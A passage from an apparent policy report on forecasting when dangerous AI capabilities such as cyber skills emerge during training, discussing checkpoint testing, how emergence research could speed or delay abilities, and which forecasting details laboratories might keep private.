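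People have a mixed record of predicting such trends. CSET describes forecasting competitions with real money at stake, run by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021, forecasters badly underestimated how well language models would do on some benchmarks a year later. Their 2022 predictions for 2023 were much more accurate. These forecasts covered finished models, but developers face the harder task of predicting a specific ability in the middle of a training run.

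Testing many checkpoints of a single large training run on the same cyber tasks would give stronger evidence, if each checkpoint got enough attempts to tell a jump from noise. With 100 attempts per checkpoint instead of 10, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% would be unmistakable. Anthropic may already have some data like this from its snapshot tests.

### Forecasts that are also recipes

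A theory that predicts when an ability will appear has to identify what determines the timing, and developers can use that knowledge to make the ability appear sooner. Much of the research described so far could be used this way. Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition in the data shortens plateaus. Huang and colleagues show that adding problems of intermediate difficulty makes hard ones learnable much sooner, and Sun and colleagues describe step by step how to teach a model a task it fails in all 128 attempts. Baherwani and colleagues hope that better data and architectures will remove the attention bottleneck, so that capabilities appear more efficiently. None of these teams set out to make dangerous abilities arrive sooner, but their methods could be used for those abilities as well as for useful ones.

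How much this matters depends on whether developers would find the same shortcuts anyway. They have strong commercial reasons to look for faster training methods, and they can test changes by trial and error without a theory. If they would find them anyway, publishing the theory adds little to the speed of progress and may make that progress much easier to foresee. The argument is weaker for a smaller group that wants one dangerous skill and can't afford many trials, because a formula for the fastest route would save it most of the cost.

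Changing the content or order of training data can also delay or prevent an ability. In Dong's experiment, induction failed to form when the passages where it helps prediction came too late in training. A developer who understood what a hacking skill depends on could remove the relevant data, or schedule it so that the skill developed only after security measures were in place.

In Huang and colleagues' model, a smoother training mixture, with the gaps between difficulty levels filled in, brings the hardest ability sooner. But it also replaces a long period without visible progress and then a jump with steady progress that ordinary tests can track. A developer might reasonably prefer an earlier, gradual gain to a later, sudden one, provided that the tests ran often enough to catch it.

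Some kinds of forecast reveal less than others about how to produce a dangerous capability. Howe's proportional rule helps a developer monitor a run but does not show how to speed it up. Fitted laws that relate the date of a jump to batch size, repetition or difficulty are more sensitive because a developer can change each of these variables. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues requires the forecaster to build models that have the dangerous ability before the main model does. A laboratory could publish the lead times and false-alarm rates that outsiders need to judge its alarms, while keeping the fitted laws and fine-tuned models private.
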